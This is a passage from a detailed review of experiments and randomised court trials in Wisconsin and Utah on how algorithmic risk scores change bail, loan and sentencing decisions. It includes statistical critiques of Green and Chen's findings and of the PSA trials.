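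One version of the objection, that deciders ignored the scores completely, can't be right, because rejection rates fell more for applicants whose estimates fell more. But deciders could have used the scores to tell safer applicants from riskier ones without lowering their view of applicants in general.

Green and Chen also consider whether the scores simply made decisions more erratic. They reject this idea because detention fell by a statistically significant amount and because decisions and estimates tended to move in the same direction.

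Another possibility is that seeing a score changed people's view of something other than risk, such as the benefits of a home improvement loan. Green and Chen see little reason why a default estimate would make a loan seem so much less worthwhile, and say the effect on applicants would be similar even if it did. Their exit survey gives this reply some support, because participants who saw a score gave slightly more importance to equity than the others did, though the difference could be due to chance.

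### What the figures 1.9% and 8.3% mean

Green and Chen report in their abstract that the change in how people weighed risk increased racial disparity in detention by 1.9% and reduced government aid by 8.3%. Both figures are percentage-point differences from a hypothetical case in which scores change only people's estimates of risk.

| Simulated loan decisions | Rejected | "Accuracy" |
|---|---|---|
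| No score | 22.2% | 70.8% |
| Score changes estimates only | 14.9% | 75.6% |
| Score changes estimates and weighing | 23.2% | 70.7% |

The 8.3 is the difference between rejection rates of 23.2% and 14.9%. Approvals would fall from 85.1% to 76.8%, about 10% fewer loans than in the estimates-only case. Compared with having no score, approvals fell by one percentage point, which was not a significant change. Readers of the abstract could easily mistake the 8.3% for a cut in lending by lenders who saw a score. It is the model's estimate of the share of applications that participants rejected but would have approved if they had treated their new estimates as they treated the old ones.

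The racial disparity of 7.5 points is also 1.9 points, or about a third, wider than in the estimates-only case. The paper's very small p-values for these differences don't account for the uncertainty in the formulas.

"Accuracy" in the table means the share of decisions that matched the outcome, with rejection counted as correct when the borrower defaulted. In the experiment itself, it rose from 56.7% to 58.4% for bail and fell from 72.2% to 70.5% for loans. But a participant who released every defendant would have scored 64%, and one who approved every loan would have scored nearly 85%. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, such as a needless night in jail and a missed court date, but nobody told participants to weigh them equally. The fall for loans therefore doesn't show that participants made worse decisions.

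The problem is common in this kind of research. Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, and found that only 10 gave participants enough information to work out the best choice in at least one condition.

### Did people deciding on loans really expect 38.5% to default?

No outside group appears to have repeated the experiment or published a critique of its method. But the paper's tables raise two further doubts that Green and Chen don't address. The more serious one concerns the 38.5% figure in the loan setting.

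The people who made loan decisions never had to state the risk as a percentage, and they may have assumed it was below 38.5% all along. If so, their perceived risk fell by much less than it seemed to, or not at all.

People's answers to probability questions often depend on how researchers ask. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring subjective probabilities*, describe a common finding that people choose 50% too often, perhaps to express "I don't know". Slovic and Monahan (1995), in *Probability, danger, and coercion*, gave young adults short descriptions of mental patients and asked them to judge the chance that each patient would harm someone. Their answers predicted whether they favoured forced treatment, but depended strongly on the answer scale. Hullman and colleagues call such problems "elicitation errors", meaning that an answer doesn't reflect what the person had in mind.

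Participants seem to have been unsure of their loan predictions. Without a score, their average estimates were 40.6% for defendants and 38.5% for loan applicants, although the actual rates of bad outcomes were 36.0% and 15.3%. Their estimates for loan applicants also hardly varied with the facts in the profiles. A score would have given them a better idea of where on the scale to answer.

If the deciders acted on an average risk of about 24% with or without a score, and always weighed that risk the same way, they would reject the same share of applicants in both conditions. But the regression would assign a risk of 38.5% to the group that saw no score and 24.3% to the group that saw one. Using the slope fitted without a score, the apparent increase in harshness would be 0.60 × 1.42 = 0.85 in log odds, close to the 0.86 in the worked example.

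That match doesn't prove the doubt correct, because any explanation, including Green and Chen's, in which rejections stay the same while stated estimates fall by 14 points will produce a similar number. Their data can't show which explanation is correct.

The 38.5% may reflect how often laypeople really believe such borrowers default, especially after reading that the programme serves people whom banks turn away. The payment rule also rewarded honest answers, but the bonus was at most $1 for 40 predictions. If it rose in proportion to prediction quality, improving from 0.75 to 0.83 would have earned a participant another 8 cents.

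Telling all participants at the start that about 15% of borrowers default would help test Green and Chen's explanation. Hullman and colleagues recommend giving this kind of background information in any case. If participants who saw a score still rejected more applicants at the same perceived risk, the explanation would be much stronger.

A similar doubt applies to part of the bail result. Seeing a score didn't lower people's risk predictions much on average, but a missed court date then changed those predictions by 20 points instead of 28. If people still treated defendants with and without a missed court date exactly as before, the same difference in detention would correspond to a smaller difference in perceived risk, and the fitted slope would be steeper by a factor of 28 ÷ 20, or 1.4. The slope actually rose by a factor of 1.45.

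This can't be the full explanation for bail, because prior arrests and age had more effect on predictions made with a score, which would change the slope in the opposite direction. Still, the lines cross at about 42%, close to the average perceived risk, which is roughly where they would cross if stated estimates had moved towards the average while decisions stayed much the same.

### Noise and the fitted slopes

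The second doubt is about random error in the averages that stand in for perceived risk. Such error makes a fitted slope too flat, and the size of the distortion depends on how much people's average estimates really differ from one defendant or applicant to another. As a rough rule:

fitted slope ≈ true slope × real variance ÷ (real variance + error variance)

The error variance is about 5.2², or 27. If real differences have a standard deviation of 15 points among defendants and 5 points among loan applicants, the fitted slope is about 89% of the true slope for bail and 48% for loans. The paper doesn't report these standard deviations, but without a score the one for defendants is probably larger, because a single missed court date moved bail estimates by 28 points and nothing in the loan profiles moved estimates nearly as much.

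The distortion therefore probably matters little for bail. Bail estimates varied widely with or without a score, so unequal flattening could hardly have raised the slope from 0.60 to 0.87.

For loans, it makes the similarity between the slopes of 0.60 and 0.65 unreliable. The true slope without a score could be twice the fitted one, while the fitted slope with a score would be nearer the truth because estimates varied more between applicants. So the score may not have raised the odds of rejection by about the same factor at every level of risk.

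But this error wouldn't create the loan result. If the true slope without a score is steeper, the fall in perceived risk from 38.5% to 24.3% should have reduced rejections even further. With a slope of 1.2 instead of 0.60, a typical participant's rejection rate would have fallen from 14% to about 3%, instead of 6%. That would widen the gap between expected and actual rejections, so explaining it would take a larger change in how participants weighed risk. Green and Chen's loan conclusion therefore broadly holds despite the noise, but the doubt about the answer scale could remove most of it.

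### Participants did not report a change

After making their decisions, participants divided 100 points among four considerations according to how much each should matter to a judge or loan officer. Seeing a risk score did not significantly change their answers. In the bail setting, preventing crime by holding people in jail received 30.9 points from participants without a score and 29.9 from those with one, while freedom received 25.8 and 26.7. In the loan setting, the likelihood of repayment received 41.0 and 39.3. On a separate question, participants who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

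Green and Chen infer that people didn't recognise how the score had affected them. If that is right and judges are similar, a judge's assurance that a score made no difference, like the one in *Loomis*, is poor evidence. But if the answer scale produced the loan results, participants who reported no change in their priorities may have been correct.

### Why the two settings differed

Green and Chen say they don't know why scores affected bail and loan decisions differently. They guess, but didn't test, that people already think about risk when they decide bail, so a score strengthens that habit. People may think less about risk when they decide government loans, so a score gives them a new worry and makes them more cautious in general.

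Two of the researchers' own results fit this guess badly. Participants without a score gave the likelihood of repayment more points than any other consideration, so they were already considering risk. Without a score, the fitted slope was also 0.60 in both settings, so an extra ten points of perceived risk raised the odds of a negative decision by the same factor. If noise flattened the loan slope more than the bail slope, people were reacting more strongly to risk in loans than in bail.

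A later paper, *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022), offers a different explanation of why scores affect decisions. It models a person who treats an algorithm's output as a default and is reluctant to depart from it. A judge might hesitate to release someone whom a tool has rated high-risk, whatever she believes about him. Decision-makers in this model respond too strongly to the algorithm. That would fit the bail pattern, in which decisions became more lenient at low risk and harsher at high risk, although Green and Chen's tool gave only a percentage and no recommendation. The model fits the loan pattern less well, because most applicants had low risk scores and reluctance to contradict them should have led to more approvals.

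The simplest difference between the settings is that, without a score, participants' estimates were close to the actual rate for defendants but more than twice the actual rate for loan applicants. Seeing a score therefore moved the average estimate by less than 2 points for defendants and by 14 points for loan applicants. If the people making decisions never shared the inflated loan estimates, the contrast between the two results can be explained without assuming that people think differently about bail and loans.

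## Experiments with other laypeople, law students, judges and court staff

If judges react to risk scores as Green and Chen's participants did in 2021, other experiments should show signs of it. Researchers have shown scores to laypeople, law students, judges and probation officers, and in each group the scores changed either estimates of risk or the sentences people chose. The size of the changes, and which defendants they hurt, varied considerably between experiments.

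### How far a score moves a layperson's estimate

Two years before their main experiment, in *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 Mechanical Turk workers to estimate the chance that defendants would miss court or be rearrested if released. The workers did not have to decide whether to jail anyone. Each judged 25 defendants from a pool of 500. Of the workers, 304 saw a risk assessment tool's percentage and 250 did not. The researchers had built the tool from the same court records and the same five facts as the later bail tool.

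For each defendant, the researchers measured how strongly the score pulled people's estimates towards it:

influence = (average estimate with score − average estimate without) ÷ (score − average estimate without)

An influence of 0 means that people ignored the score, and 1 means that they adopted it. Suppose people who don't see the score estimate a defendant's risk at 30%, and the tool estimates it at 40%. If people who see the score estimate 36% on average, its influence is 0.6. The average in the experiment was 0.61, so participants relied on the tool somewhat more than on their own judgment.

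When the score was lower than people's own estimates, its influence was about 0.6 for both Black and white defendants, and it cut estimates by an average of 14 points for both. When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. Green and Chen report this as a 25.9% stronger influence, but the difference is smaller than that figure suggests. In the example above, the estimate would rise from 30% to 36.8% for a Black defendant and to 35.4% for a white one. On average, estimates actually rose by 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white ones, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.076). A second test gave p = 0.003, but it counted each participant's 25 predictions separately.

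Green and Chen also measured how often people who saw a score departed from it. Participants went above the score for 30.0% of Black defendants and 22.0% of white defendants, and below it for 29.2% of Black defendants and 37.2% of white defendants. Race itself did not explain these departures. Participants went higher for people with prior arrests, convictions and missed court dates, which are more common in the records of Black defendants and which the tool had already counted. The use of scores in court could plausibly go wrong in the same way. But this measure does not compare participants with people who saw no score, who may also have given these facts too much weight.

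Participants could generally tell how heavily they had relied on the tool. This is in slight tension with Green and Chen's later inference that people didn't recognise how a score had affected their decisions. Both could be true, since someone may notice that the score has changed her estimate without noticing that she now cares more about risk.

### Why another experiment found so little change

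*Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019) seems at first to show a much weaker effect. The researchers used Prolific, a website for finding research participants, to recruit 103 Americans who said they had served on a jury. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. They then saw a tool's yes-or-no prediction, with a note that the tool was right 68% of the time, and answered again. They changed only 390 of 5,150 answers, or 7.6%.

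In most cases (3,692), participants already agreed with the tool and had no reason to change their answers. In the 1,458 cases where they disagreed, they switched to the tool's answer 340 times (23%). They also changed 50 answers that had matched the tool's. Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 60.2% to 61.6%.

Participants who disagreed with the tool were, if anything, easier to persuade when it predicted a new crime. Its advice reduced those disagreements from 309 to 229 (26%), compared with a fall from 1,149 to 939 (18%) when it predicted no new crime. The researchers conclude that advice had more effect when it predicted no new crime, and 260 of the 390 changes did go in that direction. But participants had predicted crime much more often than the tool did, so more of their predictions could change that way.

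In two follow-up studies, the researchers tried to make people use the advice more. Telling participants after every case whether the defendant had reoffended made no visible difference, and neither did paying them for correct answers. Paying them to follow the tool did make them use its advice more. Each version had only 20 participants, so the studies could easily have missed a moderate effect.

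Even among disagreements, 23% is well below the influence of 0.61 in the earlier experiment. Part of the gap comes from the type of answer, because an estimate can rise from 20% to 40% without turning a "no" into a "yes". The order probably matters too, since Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' participants answered before they saw any advice, while Green and Chen's saw the score alongside the facts. A judge who finds a score in the file has not yet written down an answer, so she is closer to Green and Chen's participants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the effect of advice in these lab studies "modest", which fits the Florida cases better than the earlier experiment.

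Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked for predictions because laypeople differ in their attitudes to crime and jail, and they wanted to keep those attitudes out of the answers. This gives a cleaner measure of how people take advice, but also removes the part of a bail decision that Green and Chen later set out to study. Grgić-Hlača's team preferred laypeople to judges partly because judges would differ in their experience of such tools. That reason isn't very convincing, since random assignment would spread experienced judges across both groups.

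### What scores did to sentences

Starr (2014), in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, argued that risk tools would lead judges to give more weight to the risk of reoffending compared with other considerations, not just replace their guesses about that risk with better ones. Her evidence included a randomised experiment with fictional cases. According to Green and Chen, 83 law students imposed simulated sentences, and showing them a risk assessment raised the sentence for a high-risk defendant and lowered it for a low-risk one.

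This looks like the pattern in Green and Chen's bail results, where people became harsher at high risk and more lenient at low risk. But a score can widen the gap between sentences without changing how much weight people give to risk. Suppose, hypothetically, that students give 28 months to a defendant whose risk they estimate at 45%, and add or subtract a fixed amount for every percentage point above or below that.

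| | Estimated risk (high-risk and low-risk defendant) | Months per point | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 50% and 40% | 0.4 | 30 and 26 months |
| Score changes only the estimates | 65% and 25% | 0.4 | 36 and 20 months |
| Score changes only the weight | 50% and 40% | 1.6 | 36 and 20 months |

Nobody could tell from the sentences alone which of the two changes had taken place. Starr may be right about the weight of risk, but knowing whether the sentences became longer or shorter isn't enough to show that she is.

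The best experiment with real judges is also about sentencing. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, randomly gave 340 judges one of four versions of a drug case and asked them to choose probation, jail or prison. The defendant was either a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school or a computer technician with a degree. The file either included risk assessment information, which put him at medium risk, or left it out. Everything else was the same. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, a summary that quotes the paper at length, gives these chances of a jail or prison sentence:

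| | Poorer defendant | Richer defendant | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% | 52.7% |
| Risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% | 52.8% |
| Change in points | +15.4 | −15.1 | About 0 |

Judges were about 14 points more lenient to the poorer man without the risk information and about 17 points harsher to him with it. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of the risk information depends on the defendant's class. Its size is 15.4 + 15.1 = 30.5 points. A researcher who compared all the judges who saw the information with all those who didn't would have concluded that it had no effect.

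The estimate is imprecise. If the judges were split evenly, about 85 read each version, and chance alone means the true interaction could be anywhere from about 10 to 50 points. Skeem and colleagues had tentatively expected no interaction, so the result did not confirm a prediction. They warn that their experiment may overstate the effect because they deliberately chose a case that could reasonably end in either probation or incarceration, and because a real court has far more information about a defendant than a written vignette provides.

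Skeem and colleagues' explanation is that poverty can make a man seem both less to blame for what he did and more likely to do it again. Judges who see no risk information may think mostly about blame and go easier on the poorer defendant, while those who see it may think more about risk. This would be a change in how much weight judges give to risk. But the researchers also suggest that stereotypes led judges to read the same score as a sign of much greater danger in the poorer man, which would be a change in how risky they think he is. They didn't ask the judges how likely either man was to reoffend, so we can't separate the two explanations.

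The poorer man fared worse with the score and the richer man fared better, which counts against the simplest explanation, that judges only correct their risk estimates. If judges had privately thought the poorer man riskier, an identical score for both men should have brought their estimates together, helping the poorer man and hurting the richer one.

None of this transfers directly to bail. Judges can properly consider how much punishment a defendant deserves when they sentence him, but not when they set bail, because the charge is still unproven. If poverty helps a defendant at sentencing by reducing blame, it has much less chance to help him at bail, so a score may have no such leniency to reverse. The study's more general lesson, that a score can shift the burden between groups without changing the overall rate of detention, probably does apply to bail.

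### Bail ratings from people who work in the courts

Knes, Lowder and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-study examination of criminal-legal professionals' use of risk assessments in pretrial decision-making*, studied decisions closer to bail, but few of their participants were judges. They surveyed 146 American professionals, of whom 37.2% were defence lawyers, 26.4% pretrial services officers, 14.0% prosecutors and 8.3% judges (about a dozen people at most). Each respondent read three randomised vignettes and rated how likely they were to choose release on recognizance, bail, supervision or detention.

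Knes and colleagues studied how the circumstances around a risk score affect decisions. Respondents were less likely to favour release on recognizance when the defendant had no lawyer at the first hearing or when the court had a traditional bail system. Structured guidelines had no detectable effect on release, the use of bail or the bail amount. The researchers conclude that other practices limit how far people consider risk assessments, and they recommend curbing the discretionary use of bail in courts that use these tools.

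The findings don't quite establish that conclusion, though it is reasonable. A lawyer may make release more likely by arguing for it, without causing anyone to pay more attention to a score. The result for guidelines is also weak evidence against them, since a sample this small and mixed could miss a useful effect. Defence lawyers and prosecutors have opposing duties towards a defendant, so an average of their ratings doesn't correspond to any decision a court would make.

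### When the same officials estimate and decide

In *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023) did ask officials for both an estimate of risk and a decision. They recruited 309 juvenile court staff from 26 states, of whom 79.2% were probation officers and 15.2% judges or magistrates. The staff read about Michael, a 15-year-old arrested for the first time, for simple assault. The researchers randomly varied his race and whether a risk assessment had rated his risk low, moderate, high or very high. Staff estimated the chance that he would commit another crime within a year. They then read that he had tested positive for marijuana while on probation, and said how likely they were to order or recommend a residential placement, which would take him away from home.

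The category had a large effect on estimates. Staff gave Michael an average chance of 17% if the file called him low risk, 37% if moderate, and just over 50% if high or very high. But individual answers ranged from 0% to 50% for the low category and from 0% to 90% for the high one. Judges and other staff also interpreted the labels differently. For high-risk youths in general, judges put the chance of another crime at 56% and other staff at 61%, so results from probation officers may not hold exactly for judges.

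The effect on decisions was much smaller. Each step up in category raised the estimated risk by about 18.5 points, and each extra point of estimated risk was associated with a 0.19-point rise in the stated likelihood of placement. A step up in category therefore raised that likelihood by about 3.5 points (18.5 × 0.19) through its effect on the estimate. After McPhee and colleagues controlled for the estimate, the category itself had no significant effect (−1.5 points, 95% confidence interval −5.3 to 2.3).

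Officials who held the same estimate made similar decisions whichever category they had seen. This could support the assumption behind risk scores, but it should be read cautiously because the researchers randomised the categories and not the estimates. An officer who is severe by temperament may both expect more crime and recommend more placements. Few staff wanted a placement, with an average likelihood of about 10%, so there was little room for differences to show.

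The analysis also excludes 221 people who failed at least one attention check, including 123 who failed the question about Michael's risk category. The results therefore describe only people who noticed the label, which busy officials may overlook in a real file.

The findings on race differ from those of *Disparate Interactions*. Court staff estimated a 41% chance that the white youth would commit another crime and a 36% chance for the Black youth, and race did not detectably change how the risk category affected their decisions. Staff who read a short vignette that states a boy's race may guess what the researchers are looking for and adjust their answers. Whatever the reason, seeing a score does not always raise people's risk estimates more for Black defendants.

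### What each experiment left out

To tell whether a score changes how people estimate risk or how they weigh it, researchers need to measure both people's risk estimates and their decisions, with and without the score. Each of these experiments lacks at least one of those measurements.

| Experiment | Estimates of risk | Decisions | Comparison without a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen, 2019 | Yes | No | Yes |
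| Grgić-Hlača and colleagues | Yes, as yes or no | No | Yes |
| Starr | No | Yes | Yes |
| Skeem and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| McPhee and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |

Knes and colleagues' main comparisons concern lawyers, bail customs and guidelines, so they don't bear on the distinction either.

Combining the experiments doesn't fill the gaps. Green and Chen measured the shift in laypeople's estimates, and Skeem and colleagues measured the shift in judges' sentences, but the two studies used different cases, tools and people. Although there are doubts about the 2021 experiment's method, its predictors and deciders came from the same pool and saw the same defendants.

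In experiments, judges and law students also changed their decisions when they saw a score, though not always in the same direction. This makes it harder to dismiss the 2021 bail result as peculiar to Mechanical Turk. But a 2026 review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi still found substantial gaps in what researchers know about how judges respond to algorithmic advice.

Fairly small changes to McPhee and colleagues' design could fill one of those gaps. Adding a version of Michael's file with no risk category would show how staff estimate and decide unaided. Some staff in every group would also have to decide without first naming a percentage, like the participants who made decisions in Green and Chen's experiment.

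## Randomised trials in Wisconsin and Utah courts

Trials in working courts test how risk scores affect real decisions that can send people to jail. Staff compute the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for every eligible case but show it to the judge only in cases chosen at random. The cases with and without the score shown are alike on average, so a difference in decisions that is too large to be luck must come from showing the PSA. Researchers also have the scores that the judges didn't see, so they can compare high-scoring defendants across the two groups.

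Researchers connected with Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab ran randomised trials of algorithmic risk assessments in Dane County, Wisconsin, and in four Utah counties. In both states, judges' decisions moved closer to the tool's recommendations. This barely changed the use of cash bail in Dane County but led to more releases in Utah.

### Even and odd case numbers in Dane County

The Dane County trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. According to an interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered cases in sequence. If the number was even, court staff printed the PSA for the first hearing. If it was odd, their software blocked printing.

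A judicial officer called a commissioner heard 20 to 40 cases in an afternoon, spending three to seven minutes on each. One commissioner, Jason Hanson, handled the vast majority of hearings. He read the charges and a police officer's sworn account, listened to a prosecutor and a public defender, and then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, Wisconsin's version of release on recognizance.

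In even-numbered cases, both lawyers also received the printout, and the commissioner often asked them to explain any disagreement with it. If the prosecutor agreed to a signature bond, the commissioner usually granted one. The trial therefore measured the effect of bringing the PSA into the hearing, some of which may have come from what the lawyers said.

### Why the total stayed still

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared decisions with recommendations for 1,891 people from the trial's first year, counting only each person's first arrest.

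| Tool's recommendation | Decision | PSA not shown | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| **All cash bail** | | **238 (25.2%)** | **243 (25.6%)** |
| **Decision matched recommendation** | | **69.9%** | **75.5%** |

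Agreement with the tool rose by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), a change unlikely to be due to chance. But the share of defendants given cash bail hardly changed.

Splitting the cases by recommendation shows how both can be true. Showing the PSA to the judge cut cash bail from 14.9% to 11.4% of cases where the tool recommended a signature bond, but raised it from 43.3% to 51.6% of cases where the tool recommended cash bail. The first group was nearly twice as large as the second, so for every 100 cases overall, showing the PSA led to about two fewer cash bails in the first group and about three more in the second.

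Greiner and colleagues found that signature bonds became more common for defendants with a new-arrest score of 2 or 3 and less common for those with a score of 4 to 6. This resembles the bail result in Green and Chen's 2021 experiment.

Bail amounts also varied much less when the commissioner saw the PSA, but this probably isn't the strong effect that Greiner and colleagues report. The standard deviation was $42,767 with the PSA and $59,787 without it, but most defendants owed nothing and the highest bail was $1 million. With 1,131 cases in each group, two extra $1 million bails in the group without the PSA would produce the whole difference. Their significance test also assumes that bail amounts follow a bell curve, which these plainly don't.

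### Differences by sex and race

The first full analysis of these 1,891 cases, by Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, found "little overall impact" on decisions, but suggestive differences between men and women. The counts they published give these rates of cash bail:

| | PSA not shown | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 20.9% (41 of 196) | 16.2% (33 of 204) |
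| White men | 24.1% (92 of 381) | 26.6% (100 of 376) |
| Non-white men | 28.7% (105 of 366) | 29.9% (110 of 368) |

The gap between men and women grew from 5.5 points to 12.0. On these raw counts, the 6.5-point increase has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so chance could explain it. Imai and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that groups defendants by how they would behave under different bail decisions. In that model, some increases in the gap were statistically significant, mainly where the outcome was a new violent arrest. The researchers call the evidence suggestive and warn that another difference between men and women could be responsible.

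Nearly all of the fall for women came from non-white women, whose rate dropped from 17 of 81 to 6 of 73. A handful of different decisions would have changed this pattern, and Imai and colleagues didn't estimate separate effects for white and non-white women because there were so few women.

The trial showed no detectable effect on racial differences among men. The raw gap between white and non-white men narrowed by about a point, but the standard error is more than four points, so the trial can't rule out a widening of 1.9 points, the figure from Green and Chen's simulation.

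### The final report

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarised the results for the full 30 months, with a two-year follow-up. The PSA moved decisions modestly toward its recommendations. Among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, 45% received signature bonds when the commissioner saw the PSA, compared with 58% when he didn't. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference, rising from 19% without the PSA to 30% with it.

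New arrests followed in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it, which was not a significant difference. The researchers also found no significant difference in missed court dates, violent arrests, days in jail or racial fairness. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* repeats their conclusion that the tool "failed to achieve hoped-for improvements" and adds that the study found no harm either.

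The commissioner did not expect this result. In December 2019, before the researchers had any results to share, one of them asked him what he would say if the PSA made no difference to arrests, missed court dates or jail time. "I'd be astonished," he said. He believed the tool had improved his decisions, but he may have been wrong.

One of Danser and colleagues' two tentative explanations is that bail itself had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would commit an offence or miss court on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If the PSA changed 13 decisions in every 100, as it did among defendants with a score of 5, and bail affected the behaviour of 5% of those defendants, outcomes would change in fewer than one case per 100, too few for a trial of this size to detect.

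Their other explanation is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. But this comparison includes everyone who spent at least one day out of jail. If high-scoring defendants spent more of the period in jail, they had fewer chances to miss court or be arrested again, which would make the score look less predictive than it was.

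### Judging a decision when half the outcomes are missing

That difficulty is part of the selective labels problem. When a judge releases a defendant, the court records whether the decision turned out well or badly. If a judge sets cash bail, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done without it. Researchers therefore can't count how many times cash bail was unnecessary, or calculate how often a judge is right.

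Ben-Michael and colleagues get round the problem by comparing two sets of decisions instead of grading either one. They count a decision as wrong if the defendant received a signature bond and went on to offend, or if he received cash bail but would not have offended on a signature bond. The second kind of error is invisible. But chance assigned the cases, so the share of defendants who would have behaved well on a signature bond must be about the same in both groups. Call that unknown share *q*. Then:

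needless cash bails = *q* − share given a signature bond who did not offend

Subtracting one group from the other removes *q*. The counts that Imai and colleagues published for new arrests show how this works:

| | PSA not shown | PSA shown | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, later arrested | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.1 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 52.4% | 53.1% | +0.7 |
| Needless cash bail | *q* − 52.4% | *q* − 53.1% | −0.7 |
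| **Total errors** | **unknown** | **unknown** | **−1.7** |

(The changes come from unrounded figures.)

Nobody knows how many errors the commissioner made in either group, but by these counts his error rate was 1.7 percentage points lower with the PSA. The standard error is about 3.7 points, so this is no evidence of improvement. For missed court dates, the same calculation shows a slight increase in errors. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data, also conclude that the PSA did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions. The PSA may still have helped the commissioner, because a gain of four or five points could easily go undetected in a sample this small.

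The method assumes that the PSA affects defendants' behaviour only through the bail decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that this assumption would fail if hearing the recommendation from a judge changed a defendant's behaviour. According to Greiner and colleagues, the commissioner ordinarily did mention the PSA when he announced his decision with the defendant in the room. Supervision is a more plausible problem, because the county's pretrial office usually followed the PSA's recommended level of supervision in even-numbered cases and used its own judgment in the others. Defendants with the same kind of bond could therefore have had more or fewer check-ins depending on their case number. The similar arrest rates suggest that this made little difference overall, but effects in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

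### The commissioner, the tool and a language model

The tool never set bail by itself in the trial, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could still estimate how well it would have done because they knew its recommendation in every case. The commissioner and the tool can differ in accuracy only where they disagreed. In 195 of the 943 cases without the PSA, the tool recommended cash bail but the commissioner gave a signature bond, so the defendant's conduct is on record. In the other 89 disagreements, the commissioner set cash bail against the recommendation, so how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond is unknown. Assuming the best and then the worst about those 89 people gives a range for the tool's accuracy relative to the commissioner's. Ben-Michael and colleagues use the randomisation to make such ranges as narrow as the data allow.

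Researchers found that the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) alone would have made significantly more errors than the commissioner, whether or not the commissioner had the PSA, for both missed court dates and new violent arrests. It would mostly have erred by recommending cash bail for people who would have attended court and avoided a violent arrest without it.

This result reflects the recommendations more than the scores. Dane County's grid recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while only about 6% of all defendants had a new violent arrest. Any rule that harsh will make many errors in predicting such a rare event, however well the scores rank people. A more lenient grid with the same scores would have done better on this measure. In 2020, Imai and colleagues had similarly calculated that the grid's recommendations were harsher than necessary unless a new offence or missed court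 date is considered far worse than an unnecessarily harsh decision.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a large language model as a replacement for the judge, and it too was less accurate. Their paper dates from October 2024, so the result doesn't cover later models.

### Utah judges released more people

The Utah trial took place in Davis, Morgan, Utah and Weber counties. Imai and colleagues used its data in *Triage Score* (2026). The data cover 9,855 people, again counting only first arrests. The trial randomised defendants rather than cases, so the judge either always or never saw the PSA for a given person.

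| | PSA not shown | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release, judge released | 671 (13.3%) | 867 (18.0%) |
| Tool recommended release, judge set cash bail | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Tool did not recommend release, judge released | 253 (5.0%) | 270 (5.6%) |
| **All released on recognizance** | **924 (18.3%)** | **1,137 (23.6%)** |

The bottom row is calculated from the published counts, which imply about 5,040 cases without the PSA and 4,815 with it. Judges released nearly 30% more people when they saw the PSA. This increase of 5.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.8, is far too large to be chance.

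Almost all of the change came from cases where the PSA recommended release. The percentages in the table appear to be shares of all cases in each group. If so, when the PSA recommended release, judges released 20% of defendants without seeing the recommendation and 28% when they saw it. When the PSA did not recommend release, they released about 15% without seeing it and 16% when they saw it.

In Utah, agreement with the tool rose by about 6 percentage points, much as in Dane County. Overall decisions shifted differently because the Utah judges were far harsher than the tool. The tool recommended release for about 65% of defendants, while judges released 18% when they did not have the PSA. In most disagreements, therefore, following the tool meant releasing the defendant. The Dane County commissioner was more lenient than the tool, and he moved towards cash bail slightly more often than away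 from it.

Procedure may also matter, because Utah judges made this first decision from a file, without a hearing or arguments from lawyers. The file held the charges, a statement of usually one or two paragraphs from the arresting officer, and any criminal history the judge chose to look up. A judge with so little other information might learn more from the PSA printout than a Wisconsin commissioner who has just heard from two lawyers. But the four Utah counties and one Wisconsin county differ in many ways, and two trials can't show which differences matter.

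The extra releases had no clear effect on crime. The published rates imply that about 16.3% of defendants without the PSA and 17.1% with it were arrested again within two years. This difference is about as large as its standard error.

Applying Ben-Michael and colleagues' method to the Utah figures gives a more favourable result than in Dane County. In every 100 cases, judges who saw the PSA released about 5.3 more people, of whom 0.8 had a new arrest and 4.4 did not. Errors therefore fell by about 3.6 points (standard error 0.9), which is a gain if a needless bail and a new arrest count equally. But even a poor score could have produced this gain, because releasing a few more people at random would probably also reduce errors in a court that denies release to four people in five, most of whom are not arrested again.

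### Lessons that carry over between cases

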